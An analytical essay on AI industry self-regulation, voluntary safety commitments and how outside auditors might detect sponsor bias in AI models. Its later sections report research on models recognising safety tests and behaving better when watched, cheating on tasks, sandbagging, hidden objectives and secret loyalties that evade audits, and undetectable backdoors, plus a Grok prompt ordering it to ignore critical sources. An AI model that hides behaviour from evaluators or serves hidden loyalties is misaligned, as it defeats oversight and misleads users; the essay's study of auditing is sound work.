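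According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with the power from its first day to block a release. That would give the government more control than Hassabis's plan, but the FAA's dealings with Boeing show that a public agency can also come to rely on the companies it regulates.

In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body like the one Hassabis had described. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had just accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). His worry is reasonable, because a body controlled by its largest members could write rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.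 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight of their planned standards body, but by the end of September that was no longer part of the plan. A draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies now intended to start the body themselves by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but nobody had said how it would punish a member.

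On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with the White House that calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the agreement as a self-regulatory framework. The agreement makes the political setting more favourable to the planned body, but "morally binding" commitments are not a substitute for the kind of legal authority the SEC has over FINRA.

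FINRA's history shows why that authority matters. In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, used public price data to expose a problem on the Nasdaq stock market. For 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. Investors paid that gap whenever they traded. In 1996 the SEC found that the dealers' self-regulator, FINRA's predecessor the NASD, had failed to police them properly, and made it reform.

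One of the safeguards that followed was a board on which public representatives outnumbered industry ones. In November 2026, about thirty years after the scandal, FINRA was asking the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Safeguards on the board of an AI body could come under the same pressure decades after the scandal that prompted them.

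FINRA has had mixed results with individual advisers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. But the economists could count the offenders only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories in a database that customers can also search. No comparable register exists for AI companies caught steering their users.

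Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes that bodies like FINRA can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, cites an earlier argument in the same publication for abolishing such bodies because they are private organisations that exercise government powers without being accountable. It still favours one for AI, because the technology changes faster than federal agencies usually write rules. That is a good reason to let an industry body update the tests, but not to let it operate without a supervisor.

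The larger problem for specialised AI is the limited scope of the body's tests. Hassabis wants it to look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Companies have more reason to cooperate on those dangers, because a catastrophe caused by one developer's model would hurt them all. But the proposal exempts less capable models, which many specialised systems use. And an assistant could favour sponsors even if its underlying model had passed every test, because the company building the assistant adds its own system prompt and search ranking afterwards.

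Makers of medical assistants could set up a narrower body that tests finished products for bias towards sponsors. Hospitals might enforce its standards by refusing to install assistants that failed. But hospitals would have less power over OpenEvidence than over most suppliers, because doctors can already use it for free without their hospital's help.

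## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

No industry body yet tests AI products for bias towards sponsors, so users depend mostly on what companies promise. Promises about advertising affect users most directly, but they are recent. The same companies have a longer record of promises to prevent their models from causing disasters.

### OpenAI's turn to advertising

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at Harvard University that he found the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of advertising as a last resort. In January 2026 the company announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT.

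Altman did not break a promise, because calling the business model a last resort expressed a preference and left open the possibility of using it. OpenAI now says the income helps keep its free and low-cost plans fast and reliable. But the change took only twenty months, so a chief executive's dislike of a business model is weak evidence that the company will avoid it.

OpenAI made a firmer promise about how the adverts would work. It wrote that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Altman said "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. He also promised to keep users' conversations private from advertisers.

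Altman's wording rules out selling influence, which is what Practice Fusion did. It would still allow OpenAI to train ChatGPT on a measure that also raises advertising income, such as the length of conversations, because no advertiser would be paying for a particular answer. OpenAI's own wording is broader, and a user could reasonably read it as excluding such training too.

Outsiders could test part of this pledge, because people on the free plan can turn adverts off. A researcher could randomly switch adverts on or off across several hundred free accounts, ask them all the same shopping questions, and count how often the answers favour companies that advertise. If OpenAI gives both groups the same model, a clear difference would suggest that the adverts affect the answers. Finding no difference would not rule out bias, because if advertising income had shaped the model's training, both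 groups would get the same biased answers. The best evidence of that would be in OpenAI's training records.

Nobody appears to have published evidence that OpenAI has broken the pledge. Its promise to keep adverts "visually separated" from answers is easier to check, but so vague that a thin line and a small label can satisfy it. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, calls the placements "barely-distinguished".

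### What rivals have promised

Anthropic's promise to keep adverts out of Claude is much easier to check, because a single screenshot of an advert would show that the company had broken it. Its promise that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers is as hard for an outsider to verify as OpenAI's pledge. When Anthropic announced the policy in February 2026, it also said that it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the policy. It could therefore introduce adverts, explain why, and argue that it had kept its word.

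Perplexity has moved away from advertising, while OpenAI has moved towards it. Perplexity began showing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 but had given up on advertising by early 2026, when an executive told the Financial Times that adverts would make users doubt everything. Perplexity also says that sellers cannot pay to appear among related products. This would be hard to disprove from the rankings alone, since a popular product may deserve its place, but a contract or invoice for such a payment would disprove it.

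Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that Google had no plans for adverts in the Gemini app. He was describing current plans, so Google would not break a promise by changing them.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing their models, protecting them from theft and informing the public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well the companies had kept these commitments.

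The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers independently scored every company on each one, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple signed a year after the first group. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and eleven scored zero.

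A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. High scores can also mislead. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when the same companies took other steps that undermined the same commitment.

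The study is therefore a better measure of how much evidence companies can provide of keeping their promises than of whether they kept them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored about 74% on average, and the other companies about 40%. The members may be more conscientious, or they may just have more staff to write reports.

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, information that also helps sell them. But OpenAI, which had the highest score, got no credit for reporting its models' limitations or suitable uses. A company building a drug assistant on one of those models would want to know both. None of the 30 indicators concerns conflicts of interest, so a company could have scored 100% even if its models favoured sponsors in every answer.

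In a later set of commitments, made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. Of the twenty companies that had signed, twelve had published policies by the end of 2025, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Elon Musk's company xAI issued a draft on time and promised a revised version within three months, but took more than six. Publication is the easiest part to check, and outsiders know much less about whether companies follow their frameworks.

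Even a promise with a precise number can be hard for outsiders to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team researching how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing a fifth. The promise had no yearly schedule and OpenAI published no accounts of its spending, so the public learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked to a journalist.

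### Promises that depend on competitors

Leading developers' safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make one only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind also warns in its framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

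Anthropic made the most striking change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral 2023 promise to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The company replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

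Kaplan's argument has some force for disasters, because the public is hardly any safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one builds the same system a month later. It has much less force for advertising. A company that keeps sponsors out of its answers protects its users whatever its competitors do. If it abandoned that promise because others were selling influence, it would be doing so to protect its revenue.

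OpenAI's 2025 revision also removed persuasion, a risk much closer to steering, from the dangerous abilities its framework tracked. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The new category covers manipulation severe enough to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so an assistant that talks someone into a more expensive coffee machine would fall well below the threshold. Even so, a company that measures how persuasive its models are will learn something about what they could do for an advertiser.

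Some companies have also taken safety measures that slowed their own work. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's aims match those its developers intended). He said no incident had prompted the decision.

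The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay would therefore do little for public safety, but it could still be good evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because these are better judged by how much the company gives up than by the effect on the world. Six weeks is a significant delay in a business where competitors release new models every few months. Anthropic gives up less if it can use the same computers for other work in the meantime, and Amodei said that smaller-scale research would continue.

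### The September 2026 accord

Six AI companies signed an agreement at the White House on 29 September. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The one-page text asks each company to take four steps, which The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out:

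- Adopt internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
- Have an internal team make sure that those controls work as intended.
- Hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls independently.
- Give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

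These steps would do little about steering. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended without examining whether the intention was good. The areas named in the accord do not include commercial influence, and the auditors report their findings to the company's directors, who do not have to publish them.

Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated a draft before the meeting. He had reportedly opposed the standards body that his rivals were planning, so one of the companies least keen on outside supervision helped write the alternative. Microsoft and Amazon had representatives at the lunch but did not sign. Both have an obvious interest in steering, Microsoft because Copilot carries adverts and Amazon because it runs its own shop.

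The accord contains no penalties, though it says that eventually it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

Whoever enforced the accord would also need some independence from the companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it for the company. He and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation is a reason to want a more independent enforcer than the administration, though it does not show that the administration would overlook a broken promise.

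The accord is easier to defend as a first step. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as in many ways a positive move towards a standard for self-regulation. The administration has also followed up on it. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and met the signatories on 3 December to set dates.

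By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to know whether the companies will meet them. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet every date without an auditor having completed any work.

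Dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they had done and whether the commitment had changed anything. For this accord, the report would be due at the end of March 2027. Whether the accord changed anything matters because, as NPR points out, the signatories already did some of what it asks or had promised to do it before.

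Companies are still making new promises. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### Does company structure protect promises?

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that their legal structure makes them more trustworthy than an ordinary company. Each is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter, whereas directors of an ordinary Delaware company answer chiefly to shareholders.

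A user who thinks the directors struck the wrong balance cannot sue them for it. Only shareholders can, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 therefore greatly lowered the threshold. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so 2% would be about $35 billion. Far more investors can now afford to bring a case, but they also profit when the company does, and some might sue because they think the directors sacrificed too much revenue to keep a promise.

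Each company has a further safeguard. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and since it restructured in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has appointed the directors of the business. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. Whether this rule covers advertising depends on what counts as safety. A chatbot helping someone make a weapon is plainly a safety issue, but one slightly favouring a sponsor's drug probably is not, although the bias might affect many more people.

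Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. This is sensible protection against trustees who behave badly, but such a majority could also weaken the trust.

Neither structure has prevented its company from changing course. OpenAI introduced adverts four months after its restructuring, and Anthropic's trust was in place when the company dropped its promise to pause. The trustees or the foundation may have blocked worse decisions in private, and may have sincerely agreed with these. Such powers are also hard to use. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. The company reinstated him within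 five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

A company's governance structure could help more if it included a specific promise. For example, Anthropic's charter could forbid paid placement in Claude's answers and require the trustees' consent to change that rule. Dropping the promise would then require a formal decision by people who would not profit from dropping it, whereas managers can revise a promise made in a blog post whenever they like.

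### Critics and departing staff

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems in summer 2026, which gave critics of self-policing their strongest recent evidence. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the consequences of such failures would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

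The companies reply that they already slow down when they need to. Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark, because OpenAI would not have to hold models back if safety never slowed its progress. Zuckerberg called the accord a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do.

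The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* describes a more promising pair of commitments. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would give outside evaluators the same access as employees and let them publish findings without editorial control, apart from limited redactions. These promises are easier to check than most because an evaluator that is refused access can complain publicly, though one that depends on the companies for income might hesitate.

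Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken a promise. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its technology hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Earlier that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

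Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because he knew what went into the reports outsiders use to judge OpenAI. But people who resign are not typical of staff, and many colleagues with similar information stayed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading developers. If many took his advice, those companies would lose some of the people most likely to notice and report a broken promise.

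Of the resignations, Zoë Hitzig's bears most directly on steering. Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, left in February 2026 as the first adverts appeared in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. She did not think adverts were immoral in themselves, and she expected the first ones to follow the company's principles. But she feared that later ones would not, because advertising revenue would give OpenAI a strong incentive to override its own rules.

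## Can outside tests show whom a model was trained to serve?

If advertising income led a company to override its own rules, the effect would appear in its product's answers, which anyone with an account can collect. But someone testing a finished product doesn't know its instructions or whether it is biased, whereas the researchers in the flight and book experiments wrote the instructions themselves and knew what bias to look for.

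### Counting answers

The basic black-box test uses matched questions that differ only in which option earns the company money. For the hypothetical drug assistant, a tester could write cases in which two drugs suit the patient equally well, and ask about each case twice. One version includes a sponsor's drug, and the other replaces it with a similar drug from a company that does not advertise. The tester starts a new conversation for every question and compares how often the assistant picks the sponsor's drug with how often it picks the replacement.

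Finding a fair replacement is difficult because sponsors' drugs tend to be well known, and models favour well-known brands even when nobody pays. It may be better to compare the same drug before and after its maker starts advertising, since a drug rarely becomes famous in a month. The company may have updated its model in the meantime, so the tester should also track some drugs whose makers did not start advertising.

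Even an honest assistant's percentages will differ a little between the two groups by chance. Suppose it picks the drug in question half the time, and the tester wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real tilt. Each group then needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / t² = 3.92 / t²

answers, where t is the size of the tilt. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chosen error rates, 0.25 measures how much a fifty-fifty choice varies, and the 2 is there because the tester has to estimate both percentages. The doctor who needed 780 answers to notice a five-point tilt already knew the honest figure. A tester who does not know it needs about four times as many answers in all.

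| Tilt towards the sponsor | Answers needed in each group | Recommendations shifted per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 27,000 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 13,500 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 5,400 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 2,700 |

The last column assumes that the assistant gives 27 million answers a month, roughly OpenEvidence's volume, and that one in a hundred involves a choice between a sponsor's drug and an equally good alternative. If half of the 2,700 monthly recommendations in the bottom row led to prescriptions, each worth $3,000 to the manufacturer, a one-point tilt would bring the manufacturer about $49 million a year. The company would receive only part of that, but it would still be a lot of money, and outside testers would need 78,400 answers to detect the tilt.

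Using the same cases in both groups reduces the number needed, because much of the random variation cancels out. If the assistant makes the same choice in four out of five pairs, about 630 pairs are enough to detect a five-point tilt. But if those pairs come from a handful of cases repeated hundreds of times, the result applies only to those cases.

A tester who checks 100 drugs separately will also raise about five false alarms against an honest company. To prevent this, the tester needs a stricter threshold and about 2.4 times as many answers per drug.

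At a cent each, 78,400 answers would cost $784. Access is a bigger obstacle than cost. OpenEvidence is free to licensed clinicians, so a tester would need doctors' help, and no ordinary doctor asks tens of thousands of questions.

*Distill to Detect* (2026) gives an AI auditor a strategy for cases where the tester has no idea what a model might favour. The auditor asks a very short question, such as "Name something you like", clears the conversation and asks another. After 15 to 20 answers, it looks for anything that comes up suspiciously often. This can expose a strong preference, but 20 answers are too few to reveal a five-point tilt, because something the model favours 50% of the time could easily come up in 30% or 70% of them.

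A subtle bias may also come from a single sentence in the system prompt. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) describes a test with 100 versions of a model, half of which have a one-sentence instruction to prefer "time-tested, natural approaches". The versions also differ in their field of expertise and intended audience, so an auditor who sees only the answers has to separate the bias from innocent variation, as testers of real products must.

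### How a biased product can pass

A company may steer only some users, or only on some topics. Suppose the drug assistant has a five-point tilt, but only in questions about one disease out of fifty. In a test spread evenly over all fifty, the average tilt is 0.1 points, which takes nearly four million answers per group to detect. A tester who knew which disease to examine would need 1,570 answers per group. Bias can also depend on the user, as it did in the flight tests, where it varied with how wealthy the user appeared.

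The company can also change the product after the test, and unannounced tests are a good defence against this. If the company steered doctors on a quarter of all days, twelve tests on randomly chosen days would have a 97% chance of falling on at least one of those days. But each test would have to be large enough to detect the steering by itself.

The third possibility is that the product behaves differently during a test. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Rozenshtein and his guest, the former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, discuss how to protect AI safety tests against deception, which the episode's description calls the "Volkswagen problem".

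### Volkswagen's test mode

American regulators tested new cars' emissions in a laboratory, where the wheels turned on rollers, the steering wheel hardly moved and the driver followed a published schedule of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected these tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

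The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. They put portable equipment in three cars and drove them on city streets, motorways and mountain roads. According to the results, published in May 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed emissions tests in California's laboratory.

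Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator kept testing. The regulator ran one part of the standard schedule repeatedly, unlike the official test, and emissions rose as the run went on. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests.

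The engineers succeeded because they tested the cars outside the conditions Volkswagen had planned for and could compare the results with those from the laboratory. An AI tester could do something similar by asking ordinary doctors to share their real questions and the model's answers, with patients' details removed, then comparing these with the results of a formal test. A large gap would deserve an explanation, whatever its cause.

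Cars were easier to test than AI models for two reasons. The law set an emissions limit in grams per mile, whereas doctors' everyday questions rarely come in matched pairs to compare. Volkswagen also could not secretly change a car from one day to the next once it was on the road, while an AI company runs its product on its own computers and can change it at any time.

### Models that suspect a test

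An AI company could write software that recognises testers' accounts. A model may also change its behaviour because something in the question suggests a test, even if no one at the company arranged this.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, it reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than it expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

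AISI also found that models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model could solve problems that would take about six. Choosing between two drugs takes much less thought, so a tester who reads a model's reasoning cannot count on finding the sponsor mentioned there.

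A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the answers, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which did better in tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results considerably, and telling it a false purpose moved them the other way. So a tester looking for sponsor bias should worry mainly about the model guessing the test's purpose.

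Another result is closer to Volkswagen's. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reported giving Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a built-in temptation to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at the benchmark's purpose, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

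Developers could publish more about how awareness of being tested affects their models. Anthropic found that this awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders do not know which way to correct the test results.

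Like some American models, two Chinese ones, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can detect safety tests, according to research by Neo Research described in Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026). Published tests are especially easy to recognise. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where Claude Opus 4.6 identified a well-known web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

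None of these studies measured sponsor bias, so nobody knows whether a model that favours sponsors would appear unbiased when a question looked like a test. Testers can still guard against this by taking their questions from doctors' everyday work, keeping them secret, and never mentioning advertising.

### Searching for a planted objective

Matched questions work when the tester has a particular bias in mind. Researchers have also trained an objective into a model to test whether auditors could find it without being told what it was.

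*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise of this kind, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would earn a high score from the system that graded its answers, even when this did not help the user. Commercial training could produce something similar by accident, as with the drug assistant that learned to hold doctors' attention.

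*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how four teams tried to identify the model's objective and three succeeded. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only black-box access. One failure is not much evidence about black-box auditing in general, but later exercises have also shown its limits.

AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging is when a model hides what it can do. One team trained five models. Two sandbagged by underperforming on certain tests, and the other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours examining the models' answers and internal activity.

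The second team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three innocent ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it still got only two right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The first team was trying to cause false alarms, so these results are weak evidence of how often auditors would wrongly accuse an ordinary company. But auditors still need to be able to recognise when a company's product is odd for innocent reasons.

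Training the sandbagging models on just one correct answer from the relevant test did restore their full performance. This method would be less useful against steering, because when two drugs suit a patient equally, there is no uniquely correct answer to train on.

*AuditBench* covers far more cases, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours resemble commercial steering, such as self-promotion, flattery or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for the hidden behaviours. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about what the model's hidden behaviour was.

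With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did not do as well. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a regulator could hardly accuse a company of ten things in the hope that one was true. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator would probably do better.

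Through chat alone, the investigator reliably found flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding, because these appeared in ordinary answers. It rarely found the behaviour of a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. With a tool that made the model write users' messages as well as its own, the investigator found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of that model. The users in those messages said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew where to look.

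Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied an even narrower bias. They trained three models of different sizes to favour a particular politician in specific circumstances. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that fitted those circumstances, and in no more than 2.5% of similar ones that did not. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques never detected it when they did not know which politician the model favoured. Once they knew, their highest detection rate was 17%.

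An auditor of the drug assistant can learn the sponsors' names from the adverts. The auditor can then test how the model treats each sponsor's products, without having to ask the model about its bias. If the company secretly favoured one of its investors, the adverts would not show the auditor which investor's products to test.

### Behaviour that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret pattern. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer could backdoor a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no feasible amount of black-box testing would detect it. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can forge a digital signature in a reasonable time. For some learning algorithms, even someone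 who has the weights and the training data could not feasibly detect the backdoor.

This seriously limits testing for sabotage, but limits testing for commercial steering less. A secret pattern affects only the people whose input contains it, and a sponsor earns nothing from recommendations that ordinary doctors never see. A bias that makes a lot of money has to appear in the answers to ordinary questions, and a tester who collects enough of those answers can find it. The danger is greater where a company could profit from treating a few people differently, as with a screening tool that always approves certain job applicants.

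*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the problem further for backdoors that a model learns purely from the labels on its training examples. Kaneko proves that any procedure that teaches a model the hidden rule in this way can also teach it to an investigator, so an investigator with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

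But the investigator needs examples labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, and obtaining them may be the hardest part. The proof also does not cover backdoors installed by other means, including those in the 2022 result.

### Prompts, records and proofs of training

The system prompt is the easiest thing to inspect, and it can be revealing. In February 2025, users of xAI's assistant Grok got it to display its instructions, which included an order to ignore sources saying that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. Three months later, after another unauthorised change, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, so publication is practical.

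A published prompt shows what the company says its instructions are. To keep the company from rewriting old versions unnoticed, an auditor could ask it to publish a fingerprint of the prompt every day. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single word. The auditor can later check the full prompts against the fingerprints. This costs almost nothing and uses decades-old cryptography, but it does not prove that the product used those prompts. Some cloud providers rent out chips that can certify which software they are running, and a company could use them to provide that evidence.

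Training records reveal more than a prompt does, because they include the examples, the reward formula and the history of changes. An auditor could check them to see whether the drug assistant's reward gave any weight to advertising income. Companies could open such records today, but this would take specialists' time and expose trade secrets, and perhaps patients' data.

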